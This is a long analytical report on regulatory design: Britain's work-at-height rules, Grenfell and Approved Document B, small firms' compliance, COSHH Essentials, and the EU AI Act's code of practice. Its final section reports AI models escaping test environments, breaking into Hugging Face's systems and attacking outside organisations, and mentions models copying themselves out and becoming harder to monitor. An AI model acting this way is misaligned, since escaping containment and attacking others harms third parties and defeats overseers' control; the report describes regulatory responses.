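The Commission dropped the two-metre threshold. The *Work at Height Regulations 2005* apply wherever someone could fall far enough to be injured. An employer must avoid such work if possible, and otherwise use equipment or other measures to prevent a fall. If a fall can't be prevented, the employer must reduce its distance and consequences. The Commission hoped to maintain standards for work above two metres and improve them for work below that height.

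Löfstedt thought the evidence supported this decision. In 2010/11, falls from below the old threshold of two metres caused 2,949 major injuries, compared with 475 from above it. An employer who treated work below two metres as safe would therefore have overlooked the risk behind most of these injuries.

But these counts can't show which kind of work was more dangerous, because they leave out how much of each kind workers did. Many more workers use stepladders than climb onto roofs. The next table combines Löfstedt's counts with three invented amounts of exposure.

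| Hours worked below two metres | Hours worked above | Major injuries per million hours below | Major injuries per million hours above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 50 million | 59 | 9.5 |
| 62 million | 10 million | 48 | 48 |
| 100 million | 5 million | 29 | 95 |

The same injuries could mean that an hour of work at low heights is six times as dangerous as an hour of work higher up, equally dangerous, or less than a third as dangerous. A count of major injuries also excludes deaths, which are more likely after a long fall.

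To judge whether the Commission was right, a researcher would need to estimate what would have happened if the rule had stayed, and even perfect exposure figures for 2010/11 would not be enough for that. The researcher would have to compare falls per hour worked at each height in construction before and after 2005, and allow for other changes such as better equipment. A rise in falls from above two metres would count against the decision even if falls from lower heights had become less common.

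The injuries below two metres also do not show that the rule for work above that height was useless. The Commission could have kept that specific rule and added a broader duty for lower work, which would have covered the 2,949 injuries and kept a clear instruction where a fall is most likely to kill.

An evaluation of the new regulations found that many employers had changed how they managed work at height and some had provided new equipment, but only a few managers could define work at height correctly and very few understood the requirements. Some employers complained that the law seemed to cover the bottom rung of a stepladder. HSE published guidance but no approved code for these regulations, so firms had no code to replace the simple number they had lost. Löfstedt asked for a review of the regulations and guidance by April 2013, because employers might be doing more than the law intended.

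### How examples become requirements

Advice can also become harder to change because people start treating it as law. Löfstedt found that many businesses had kettles, microwaves and other portable appliances tested every year, although the electrical safety regulations did not require this. Some contributors traced the misunderstanding to HSE's guidance. HSE had reissued the guidance in April 2011 to correct it, but Löfstedt still heard complaints and asked for further clarification.

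Solicitors in England and Wales had a similar experience. In 2011 their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, introduced a code that set mandatory outcomes, such as giving clients the information they needed to make decisions. Beneath the outcomes it listed "indicative behaviours", optional examples of how a solicitor might achieve them. Many solicitors treated these examples as a checklist of binding rules. The regulator dropped them when it brought in shorter codes in 2019.

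These firms may have been acting sensibly. A firm that follows the regulator's published method can easily explain itself to an inspector, an insurer or a court, while a firm with a better method has to prove that it works. In workplace safety, section 17 increases the pressure to follow the published method. Consultants and training companies then build their services around it, and soon a newcomer may never hear that other methods are allowed.

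Following a code's published method gives firms certainty, but it can defeat the purpose of using a code. If every firm follows that method, any error in it affects them all, and few firms try the alternatives that would reveal the error. The regulator then has to revise the code as promptly as it would a rule.

### Grenfell Tower

The worst British example comes from building safety, which has its own law. On 14 June 2017, a fire started in a kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread to new cladding on the outside and up the building, killing 72 people.

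Building law had used broad requirements since the 1980s. Requirement B4 of the *Building Regulations 2010* said that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. It did not name a material. The government published Approved Document B to explain ways of meeting this and other fire safety requirements.

An Approved Document works much like an approved code under the 1974 Act, although it is not one. Under the *Building Act 1984*, a builder who departs from the document does not break the law by doing so, but a court may treat the departure as evidence of a breach. A builder can also use compliance with the document as evidence that the requirement was met. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because a court can still find that the building breached the regulations.

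The document accepted a British fire rating called Class 0 for the outer surfaces of buildings over 18 metres tall. The tests measured how flames spread across a surface and how much heat a small sample gave off, but not how a whole wall would behave in a fire. Grenfell's main cladding panels had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A panel of this type could get a Class 0 rating because the metal protected the plastic during the tests.

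The document also said that insulation and "filler material" in the walls of tall buildings should be of limited combustibility. A government official told the public inquiry that this wording was meant to include the plastic core of a panel, but much of the industry did not read it that way.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls breached requirement B4 because they actively promoted the spread of fire. Its final report, in 2024, found that the guidance was poorly worded and could mislead designers into thinking that following it would always satisfy the law. It also found that the government had missed chances to correct the problem since a cladding fire at Knowsley Heights in 1991.

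| Year | Warning | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court in Scotland and killed a resident; a committee of MPs then called for cladding that did not burn or had passed a full-scale test | It added a large-scale test as another way to comply but kept Class 0 |
| 2001 | Panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a test the government had commissioned | It did not publish the results or tighten the guidance |
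| 2013 | After a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people, a coroner asked for clearer guidance on external walls | It promised a new edition for 2016/17, which had not appeared when Grenfell burned |
| 2014 | Industry specialists told the responsible official that designers were misunderstanding the guidance on these panels | He agreed to clarify it, but the government published no clarification before the fire |

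The government could have changed the document at any time without a new Act. The Inquiry found that the department in charge knew about the risks by 2016. It also found that the government's campaign to cut regulation so dominated the department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. The guidance was legally easy to revise, but the people responsible did not want to add to it.

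The guidance was one of several causes. The Inquiry found that the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest, manipulating tests and misleading customers. It also criticised the architect, the contractors, the landlord and the local council's building inspectors. Clearer guidance would have made the panels harder to justify, but it might not have stopped a manufacturer from hiding bad test results.

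Both sides of the wider argument can use the case. The broad requirement did not go out of date, since a wall that carried fire up a tower was unlawful whatever the guidance suggested. Someone who read requirement B4 carefully should have rejected the panels. But in practice, designers and inspectors relied on the detailed guidance, which was wrong, because it was easier to apply, as Diver's account of broad standards would suggest.

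After the fire the government chose a prescriptive rule for the most dangerous buildings. In December 2018, about 18 months after the fire, it banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres, with limited exceptions. In 2022 it extended the ban to new hotels, hostels and boarding houses, and prohibited panels with an unmodified polyethylene core on new buildings of any height. But Class 0 and the other old British ratings for how materials react to fire stayed in Approved Document B until March 2025.

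The ban therefore came sooner than the full correction of the guidance, but its new 18-metre threshold had the usual weakness of excluding buildings just below it. In November 2019 fire spread through the cladding of a student block in Bolton that stood just under 18 metres, though everyone escaped. The Inquiry later criticised the use of height alone to decide which buildings count as higher-risk, because the danger also depends on who lives there and whether they can get out.

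The government has also changed the institutions. The *Building Safety Act 2022* created a Building Safety Regulator, initially within HSE, which must approve the design of a high-rise residential building before construction starts and inspect the result before anyone moves in. This reduces reliance on guidance, because an official has to judge the actual design. These checks also need many skilled staff, and long delays in approvals led ministers to announce in 2025 that they would move the regulator out of HSE.

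In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 recommendations in the Inquiry's final report, nine of them only in principle. The Inquiry recommended revising Approved Document B promptly and warning in every section that following the guidance does not guarantee compliance with the law. It also recommended including academics among the people who advise on changes. The government has continued to amend the document, which since 30 September 2026 has called for a second staircase in new blocks of flats of 18 metres or more.

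The proposed warning would be honest, but it would make the guidance less useful to a firm that wants certainty. A safe harbour like the one New Zealand plans would have the opposite drawback. Better wording can only reduce this conflict. The safest course is to correct errors soon after someone finds them, which the government failed to do for most of the years from 1991 to 2017.

### Lifting equipment, pressure systems and hydrogen

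HSE has recently begun to re-examine two sets of regulations, on lifting equipment (1998) and pressure systems (2000). In its *Health and safety updates*, it invited employers and others to respond to two calls for evidence by 11 November 2025. Hydrogen was part of the reason for the review. Firms often store it at several hundred times atmospheric pressure, and it can make some steels brittle.

The lifting regulations require a thorough examination every six months for equipment that carries people and every year in most other cases, unless a competent person draws up a different schedule. The pressure regulations set no standard interval and instead require a written examination scheme that a competent person has drawn up or certified for the particular system. A hydrogen tank can therefore have its own inspection schedule without a change in the law, as long as the person who writes or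 certifies the scheme understands what hydrogen does to metal. New evidence about hydrogen may still require better advice in the pressure code, but Parliament does not have to set a new interval each time.

HSE dealt with hydrogen production at sea without waiting for this review. In November 2024, its board discussed a consultation on safety regulations for offshore hydrogen and carbon capture. A year later, HSE (2025) listed the regulations for final clearance. In the meantime, the board had sent the minister its proposals on workplace temperature, which needed only a change to a code. Ministers wanted the new energy industries to grow, which may explain why the regulations moved faster than the code change.

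## Can small firms comply?

When HSE revises a code, a large company can ask its safety department what has changed. In a small firm, the owner usually has to find out while also handling the accounts, the hiring and much of the ordinary work. Supporters of goal-based codes expect a good code to tell this owner what to do, while supporters of prescriptive rules think a short list of instructions would serve the owner better. Most British studies examine how small firms behave under the existing mix of broad duties and specific rules, so they provide more evidence about owners than about either kind of law.

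### What owners know

*Cultural influences on health and safety attitudes and behaviour in small businesses* (Vickers, Baldock and colleagues, 2003) reports a telephone survey of small firms for HSE, followed by interviews with managers, employees, inspectors and union representatives. Only a quarter of the firms named the 1974 Act as a law that applied to them, and no other safety law was named more often. Even in riskier industries such as construction, only about half could broadly identify the relevant legislation.

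Yet fewer than 10% said they had difficulty complying. Vickers and colleagues attributed this partly to ignorance, since owners who do not know about a duty will not report difficulty meeting it. They also warned against assuming that these workplaces were dangerous. Some inspectors knew of firms that had poor paperwork and little knowledge of the law but adequate or even good safety. Owners who took safety seriously still tended to assess risks informally, and the most structured systems were in firms with 25 or more employees.

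Later research at Loughborough University for IOSH gave little support to the claim that small firms are unaware of the law. The two studies' findings may differ because an owner can know that the law requires a safe workplace without being able to name an Act.

Betton, Branston and Tomlinson (2019) ran a more exact test in *Managerial Hubris, Trade-Associations, and Regulatory Knowledge in Micro-Firms*. They contacted 3,805 owners of English guest houses, caravan parks and other holiday accommodation with fewer than ten employees, and 706 gave valid replies. The owners rated their own knowledge of employment, discrimination, fire and safety law, then answered five true-or-false questions on each subject that applied to them. The next table rewords some of the statements as questions.

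| Question | Owners who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Must a firm with five or more employees have a written safety policy? | 93% |
| Will the minimum wage for someone over 21 be £6.50 an hour from October 2014? | 88% |
| Are small premises with no more than six beds exempt from fire regulations? | 79% |
| Must every business appoint a health and safety officer? | 54% |
| Can a firm pay family members less than the minimum wage? | 19% |

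The average score was 66%. Someone who guesses every answer on such a test will get about half right, so owners who knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would average about that.

These results should worry supporters of prescriptive rules as well as supporters of goals, because an owner can misunderstand a precise rule or go on following an old one. The minimum wage is about as precise as a rule can be, and most owners knew the figure, but few knew how it applied to relatives. About a fifth gave the wrong answer to the question about six beds, which described an exemption that no longer existed.

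Betton and colleagues describe the owners as overconfident, but the figures are stronger evidence of poor self-judgement. On average the owners rated their own knowledge at 62%, slightly below their test score. This comparison is weak evidence about overconfidence because a self-rating and a test score measure different things. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that the ratings predicted the scores perfectly. An owner's self-rating was therefore almost no guide to what he or she knew, with some owners knowing more than they thought and others much less.

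This makes it risky to rely on owners to ask for help when they need it. Trade associations may not solve the problem either. Owners rated themselves about 1.4 percentage points higher for each additional association they belonged to, but they scored no better on the test. Owners with more than ten years in the business scored about three points lower than newer ones, perhaps because they had learned the rules once and not kept up.

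### Waiting for the inspector

Ignorance only partly explains why small firms fail to comply. Yapp and Fairman, researchers at King's College London, studied why small and medium-sized food businesses failed to comply with food safety law. They found that the businesses lacked time and money, as expected, but also lacked motivation and distrusted both the law and the officers who enforced it. A clearer text would save owners time, but would probably do little to motivate those who think compliance is pointless.

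*Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), by the same two researchers, examined what owners meant by compliance. Owners tended to think that complying meant doing whatever the inspector had asked for at the last visit. If the inspector left without a complaint, they concluded that they were complying. Under the law, however, they were supposed to keep looking for hazards between visits.

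In the survey by Vickers and colleagues, about three-quarters of the firms said a safety inspector had visited them, and a third of those had to take action afterwards. Only a minority found it difficult to do what the inspector required. Inspectors were also the source of advice that small firms used most and liked best. According to Brightmine's *Pick 'n' mix*, a review of research for HSE similarly found that small firms preferred direct contact and advice about their own kind of work.

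Firms that inspectors had visited complained more about the amount of safety law, but were also more likely to think that spending on safety would pay. The visits may not have caused this difference, because inspectors choose riskier businesses, whose owners may already have had more reason to care about accidents.

An inspector turns a broad duty into a few instructions for one workplace, which is much of what a small firm seems to want. But councils have sharply cut their proactive inspections, so fewer owners now meet an inspector, and those who wait for instructions may never receive them. In research from HSE (2016), small and medium-sized firms that were targets for inspection tended to see the regulator as a threatening police force, while many others knew it only as a remote but harmless source of information.

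### What compliance costs

Löfstedt cites a survey of 2,000 small businesses in which 53% called safety regulation extremely or fairly burdensome. He also cites findings that small businesses spend about one working day a month complying with it. For businesses of all sizes, the administration for regulations that require risk assessments takes an average of about 20 hours a year and costs an average of about £350.

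He reports that small firms spend almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large firms do. The gap was even wider for controlling the risks of lifting and carrying, on which small organisations spent £341 per employee and large ones £37.

Löfstedt attributes the six-times figure to "one report". It probably comes from HSE's *Costs of compliance with health and safety regulations in SME's*, which investigated whether compliance costs were disproportionate for firms of different sizes. The study found that they were, but the firm size at which they became disproportionate varied from one law to another, which a single ratio doesn't show.

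The ratio shows that compliance is harder for small firms to afford, but not that they would pay less under prescriptive rules. Any task with a large fixed cost, including reading a rulebook, produces a similar gap. If a firm with 10 employees spends £1,000 on a risk assessment and a firm with 100 employees spends £1,700, the small firm spends £100 per employee and the large firm £17, a ratio of almost six, even though the large firm spends more in total. Prescriptive rules would help small firms only to the extent that they spared owners the cost of interpretation, as Kaplow argued, and did not require measures that a small firm could reasonably have left out.

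The owner's skill matters too. *Small business owner's capability to manage regulation and its relationship with compliance* (2011), based on interviews with 111 owners and twelve other informants, argues that the cost of a regulation depends partly on how well the owner can manage it. Two similar cafés could spend very different amounts on meeting the same duty.

Löfstedt did not think higher costs justified exempting small firms. Many work in dangerous industries such as construction, and research he cites found that small firms tend to have more accidents than large ones. OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, also found nothing in the literature to suggest that work in small European firms is healthier or safer overall.

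Löfstedt recommended exempting self-employed people whose work could not harm anyone else, about a million people by his estimate. He expected the exemption to save them little, since several regulations already excluded them and inspectors rarely enforced the rest. Its main value was to correct the impression that the law interfered where it was not needed. Parliament narrowed the duty on the self-employed in 2015.

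### Doing too little and doing too much

Under a broad duty, a small firm may leave out a necessary precaution or spend money on one that the law doesn't require. Löfstedt thought both mistakes were likely because small firms, which seldom employ a safety specialist, find "reasonably practicable" hard to interpret. Decker found concerns about both in several areas of goal-based regulation.

A small firm can easily do too little when nothing seems wrong. According to Löfstedt, a typical small business can expect an accident only once every fourteen years, so an owner may neglect a hazard for a decade without seeing any harm. Owners get even less warning of disease. OSHwiki reports that workers in small firms have higher exposures to chemicals, and that owners tend to take long-term exposure seriously only after an employee has symptoms, when better ventilation may be too late to help that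 employee.

EU law requires every employer to assess risks, but firms carry out even this basic duty unevenly. In a 2014 survey by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, about 69% of workplaces with five to nine employees said they assessed risks regularly, compared with 96% of those with at least 250. Most of the workplaces that did not assess risks said they already knew them. Some may have been right, but the English accommodation survey gives little reason to trust an owner's confidence. The European survey also left out workplaces with fewer than five employees, where the share was probably lower still.

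When small firms do more than the rules require, it often has little to do with the regulator. In research by HSE, 74% of small and medium-sized firms agreed that much of their safety activity was meant to protect them from liability for an accident. Insurers and business clients also demanded extra work. The University of Cumbria's *Business Perceptions of Regulatory Burden* adds that owners feel burdened by anxiety about being sued and about constant change, as well as by measurable costs. Many owners could not tell whether a requirement came from the government, their industry or another business.

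Some of this extra work prevents harm. Vickers and colleagues found that small builders sometimes worked under stricter supervision and received more training when they took jobs from large contractors. The work is wasted when it produces documents that nobody uses. Löfstedt heard that employers were keeping many records in case they were sued, and that insurers sometimes did not defend a claim if the paperwork was incomplete. An owner in that position may sensibly care more about how much paperwork the firm has than whether it is useful.

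### Consultants

Many owners pay consultants for advice on compliance. *Safety confusion for small firms* (Paton, 2009) reports an estimate by the Risk and Regulation Advisory Council, a government advisory body, that small organisations could save between £70 million and £140 million a year in "unnecessary" consultancy fees, and a further £50 million in managers' time, if they had more confidence in their own safety practices. Britain then had about 1,500 specialist consultancies, with sales of around £1 billion a year. The £140 million estimate assumed that a fifth of low-risk businesses would turn to HSE or other government sources for basic support, so it does not measure all the unnecessary work that consultancies sold.

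A good consultant can spot a danger that the owner has missed, but the consultant risks more by recommending too little than too much. If a worker is hurt after the consultant advised against a precaution, the client will blame the consultant, whereas a client who buys a useless precaution may never learn that it was useless. The consultant may also earn more from a longer document. An owner who cannot interpret the duty will have trouble judging the advice or its price.

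Prescriptive rules would remove some of this work, but they can also create more. British construction regulations from 2007 required firms to be competent, and Löfstedt found that an expensive collection of overlapping accreditation schemes had developed around this requirement. Small firms might have to join several to satisfy different clients. A precise legal test of competence might have prevented the confusion, but it might equally have led to one compulsory certificate and a market in courses for obtaining it.

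The 2014 European survey also suggests that a country can have a high rate of risk assessment even if few firms do the assessments themselves. In Slovenia about 94% of workplaces said they regularly assessed risks, but only 7% of those relied mainly on their own staff to do it, compared with 68% in Britain and 76% in Denmark. Management-based regulation is supposed to make firms think about their own hazards. An owner who files an outside expert's assessment without reading it has not done so, though the expert may well have written a better assessment than the owner would.

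Britain tried to improve the quality of advice by setting up a register of consultants, which had more than 2,600 members by October 2011. A register can help owners avoid unqualified advisers, but it does little to stop qualified ones from selling them more than they need. HSE has also tried to give owners enough confidence to manage without a consultant. In 2007 it announced example risk assessments to show small firms what was "good enough". By 2011 it also offered a short guide to the basics and online assessment tools for offices and shops.

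### COSHH Essentials

In 1999 HSE introduced *COSHH Essentials*, its most ambitious attempt to turn a broad duty into simple steps. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) regulations require an employer to assess the risk from a chemical and prevent or adequately control workers' exposure to it. A specialist might measure how much of the chemical is in the air and compare the results with a legal limit, but few small firms can do that or understand the results.

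The tool asks the owner for information that a small firm can usually get:

1. The owner looks up the chemical's standard hazard phrases on the label or the supplier's data sheet. The tool uses these to place it in one of five groups, from least to most harmful if inhaled. There is a separate group for chemicals that harm the skin or eyes.
2. The owner says whether the job uses grams, kilograms or tonnes of the chemical, or the equivalent amounts of a liquid.
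3. The owner says how easily the chemical gets into the air, judging by how dusty a powder is or how readily a liquid evaporates.

The tool combines the answers and recommends one of four approaches: good general ventilation, extraction or similar equipment at the source, enclosure of the process, or specialist advice. It then provides sheets that explain how to apply that approach to common tasks such as filling sacks or mixing liquids. A joinery workshop that uses a few litres of varnish might learn that it needs an extractor and how to check that the extractor works.

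*COSHH Essentials* is guidance, not an approved code, so a firm may use another method and the section 17 presumption does not apply. It shows that a regulator can give small firms precise instructions that are not binding. The instructions also vary with the hazard, and a single rule for all chemicals would have to be much longer to do the same.

Researchers have mostly tested whether the tool's predictions are right. *Evaluation of the HSE COSHH Essentials Exposure Predictive Model* (Tischer, Bredendiek-Kämper and Poppek, 2003) compared them with measurements from German workplaces. Most exposures were within or below the predicted range, but some were higher. *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) used American measurements and was more critical. It found cases in which exposure remained too high even with the recommended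 type of control. One likely reason is that ventilation varies greatly in quality, and the tool cannot account for whether a firm has installed or maintained it properly.

These studies show whether the advice is sound, but not whether small firms find it and act on it. HSE commissioned a follow-up survey, which Wiseman and Gilbert published in 2002, but it covered firms that had bought the guidance. It would have missed the owners most likely to do too little, who either did not know the guidance existed or did not care enough to pay for it.

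The tool also depends on the accuracy of the supplier's data sheet. If the sheet gives the wrong hazard phrases, the owner can follow every step correctly and still choose a control that is too weak. The tool refers the owner to a specialist for the most dangerous chemicals, so it reduces the need for consultants but does not eliminate it.

### Where machinery makers get their knowledge

Elizabeth Bluff's *Safe Design and Construction of Machinery* (2015) examines how 66 Australian manufacturers, many of them small, learned about safety. The law required them to make their machines safe, and codes and technical standards explained how. A manufacturer's mistakes matter more than most because they create a hazard for every customer who buys the machine.

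Bluff found that the people who designed the machines learned about safety mainly from their own experience, existing machines, customers and suppliers, and much less from the law or regulators. Many firms dealt with some hazards well and overlooked others, depending on which ones they had come across. For example, a designer who had seen a customer lose a finger in a press would probably think about guards but might never have considered noise.

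A designer who does not read a code of practice would probably not read a prescriptive rule either, unless a customer or inspector insisted on it. But one well-informed customer can teach a manufacturer something that it then builds into every later machine. Regulators may therefore reach more small firms by working through suppliers and large customers than by publishing another document, although bad practice can spread the same way.

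### Rules, or visits and templates?

Much of this evidence supports the case for prescriptive rules. Small firms struggle with "reasonably practicable", pay consultants to interpret it, and seldom have trouble once an inspector tells them exactly what to do. Löfstedt, who generally defended goal-setting law, thought the more prescriptive style of much EU law may have helped small businesses because they often welcome certainty.

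Supporters of goals reply that owners want specific help, which a regulator can give without binding everyone to the same method. It can visit them, give them templates and write codes for particular trades. Supporters can add that owners who do not know the existing rules are unlikely to know the new ones. In the study by Vickers and colleagues, the employees and some of the managers wanted inspectors to come more often. Löfstedt was impressed by a Scottish service that offered small firms free and confidential visits.

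Visits are expensive, however, and governments have been reluctant to pay for them. In 2003 a British pilot project sent workplace safety advisers to small firms that had no safety representatives, and it found evidence that employers and employees benefited. Löfstedt rejected a national scheme because it would probably cost too much and another layer of advisers could encourage excessive caution. A supporter of rules could fairly say that visits and templates are a good answer only if somebody provides them.

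The evidence for giving small firms specific instructions is stronger than the evidence for making those instructions binding. Vickers and colleagues and the food studies suggest that owners respond to concrete requests, but those requests came from officials who could take action against the owners. The studies therefore cannot separate the effect of clear advice from the effects of the visit or the threat of enforcement. The following comparisons could separate them.

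| Comparison | Expected result if small firms need binding rules | Expected result if they need visits and templates |
|---|---|---|
| The same list of precautions, binding in one region and voluntary in another | More small firms take the precautions where the list is binding | Little difference between the regions |
| The same binding list, with and without a visit | Most of the improvement occurs without a visit | Most of the improvement occurs only after a visit |
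| Falls from height at small and large building firms, before and after Britain dropped the two-metre rule in 2005 | Small firms' record worsens relative to that of large firms | No clear change in the difference |

A version of the regional comparison is possible in Australia, because Queensland's duty to follow a code or match its protection began eight years before the similar duty in New South Wales. Many of the two states' codes came from the same national models. A researcher could choose a hazard that both states' codes covered in similar terms and check whether small firms controlled it better in Queensland. Making the same comparison for hazards without a code would help separate the duty's effect from that of Queensland's other reforms.

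The method of measurement would matter as much as the choice of firms. Vickers and colleagues suspected that some owners had exaggerated what they did for safety, and a consultant may have prepared a firm's well-kept file. Inspectors would therefore need to look at the workplace itself, preferably unannounced and without knowing which group the firm was in. They should also look for hazards not on the binding list. If the list made owners fit more guards but ignore everything else, a count of guards would make the rule look better than it was.

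Regulators do not always keep the records such a study would need. In 2009, the Environment Agency, which enforces environmental law in England, thought it might regulate up to a million small and medium-sized firms. It relied only on expert opinion for this figure, because most of its rules do not depend on a firm's size and it had never collected data on size.

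## How AI codes and rules have done so far

AI regulators have a year or two of experience at most, compared with the fifty years of patchy records that workplace regulators can learn from. Much of that experience comes from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act combines broad duties, a code of practice, technical standards and bans.

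The Act treats AI models separately from the systems that firms build with them. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind today's leading agents, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It largely lets developers choose how to reduce the risks, and a code of practice supplies the detail.

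### How the EU wrote its code, and who signed it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The experts who led the work on safety say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that drafting took nine months. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

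Industry had a say in the code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promoted it to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Critics of the Robens committee would see those words as a warning. But the developers did not have the final say over the text, and the Commission and a board of national representatives had to confirm that the code was adequate before anyone could rely on it.

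Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had grown to 28 companies by April 2026, but in September it had only 21, with eight names gone and one added. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the Commission gave no reason for the changes. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

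The code covers most of the leading Western developers, but a company can stay out or leave at any time. An employer in Britain cannot opt out of an approved code in this way.

### The code's legal effect

A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report the measures it has taken and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the measures in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

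Sources differ on the legal benefit of following the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that it provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. The code's own safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's wording supports the more cautious reading. Article 55 offers a presumption to developers that follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support an EU law. Until such a standard exists, the article says only that developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

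| | British approved code | EU code of practice | European harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Every duty holder under the law it supports | Mainly developers that sign it | Firms that choose to follow it |
| If a firm follows it | HSE says the firm is doing enough on the matters covered | The Commission concentrates on checking that the firm keeps to the code | The law presumes that the firm complies on the matters covered |
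| If a firm does something else | A presumption can work against it in a criminal trial | It must show that its own measures are adequate | It must show compliance another way |
| How it changes | HSE revises it with a minister's consent | The Commission can organise an update, which each signatory then chooses whether to sign | Standards bodies revise it, and the Commission publishes the reference |

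Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that signed could also expect less scrutiny and smaller penalties. The EU code therefore relies more on rewards than section 17 of the British Act, which relies on the threat of a harder trial. Rewards will attract companies that already planned to follow most of the code, but companies that expect to fall short have less reason to sign.

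### What the safety chapter asks about agents

The safety chapter is mostly management-based. A developer writes a framework that explains how it will identify risks, measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must consider four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over the model

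Before releasing a model, the developer sends a report justifying the release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This process covers agents because the developer has to test the model as people will use it, including with tools and as part of a larger system. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the code lists a model's failure to coordinate with other AI systems, and its collusion with them, as sources of risk.

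A developer might give an existing model the ability to browse the web and make payments. The chapter lists access to new tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier judgement of the risk. If it does, the developer must reassess the risks and update its report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These duties keep up with changes in the technology much better than a fixed list of dangerous abilities would.

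However, the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change matters and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter does not require a spending limit or a person's approval before an agent makes a payment. It mentions ways for agents to identify themselves and communicate safely only as examples of what a developer might do.

Some parts are more precise. The chapter lists specific security protections, and a developer that leaves one out must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. This resembles Queensland's comply-or-equal duty, except that developers accept it by signing. Another part works like a small safe harbour, because a developer that assigns responsibility for risk to the people and committees it describes will normally count as having allocated it properly.

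The chapter's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are its closest equivalent to prescriptive rules. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
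| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other firms build with them. A software company that turns a signatory's model into an agent has no duties under the chapter, even if the danger comes from the tools the company chose.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office could not penalise developers under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

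The first test came from incidents that had already happened. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then said that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Gao (2026) quotes him in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to a headline linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the headline doesn't show whether the notice came before the blog post.

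The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reports that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

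OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

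These questions show how much the regulator depends on the companies for information. Four months after the first disclosure, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred. Schuett and colleagues had expected regulators to lack this kind of information.

By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings over the incidents. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission could open them in December or January. Four months is too short a time to call this a failure, since the Amey case took seven years.

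The Commission may still lose on legal grounds. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's work told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the model involved was already on sale or was a new version of one that was.

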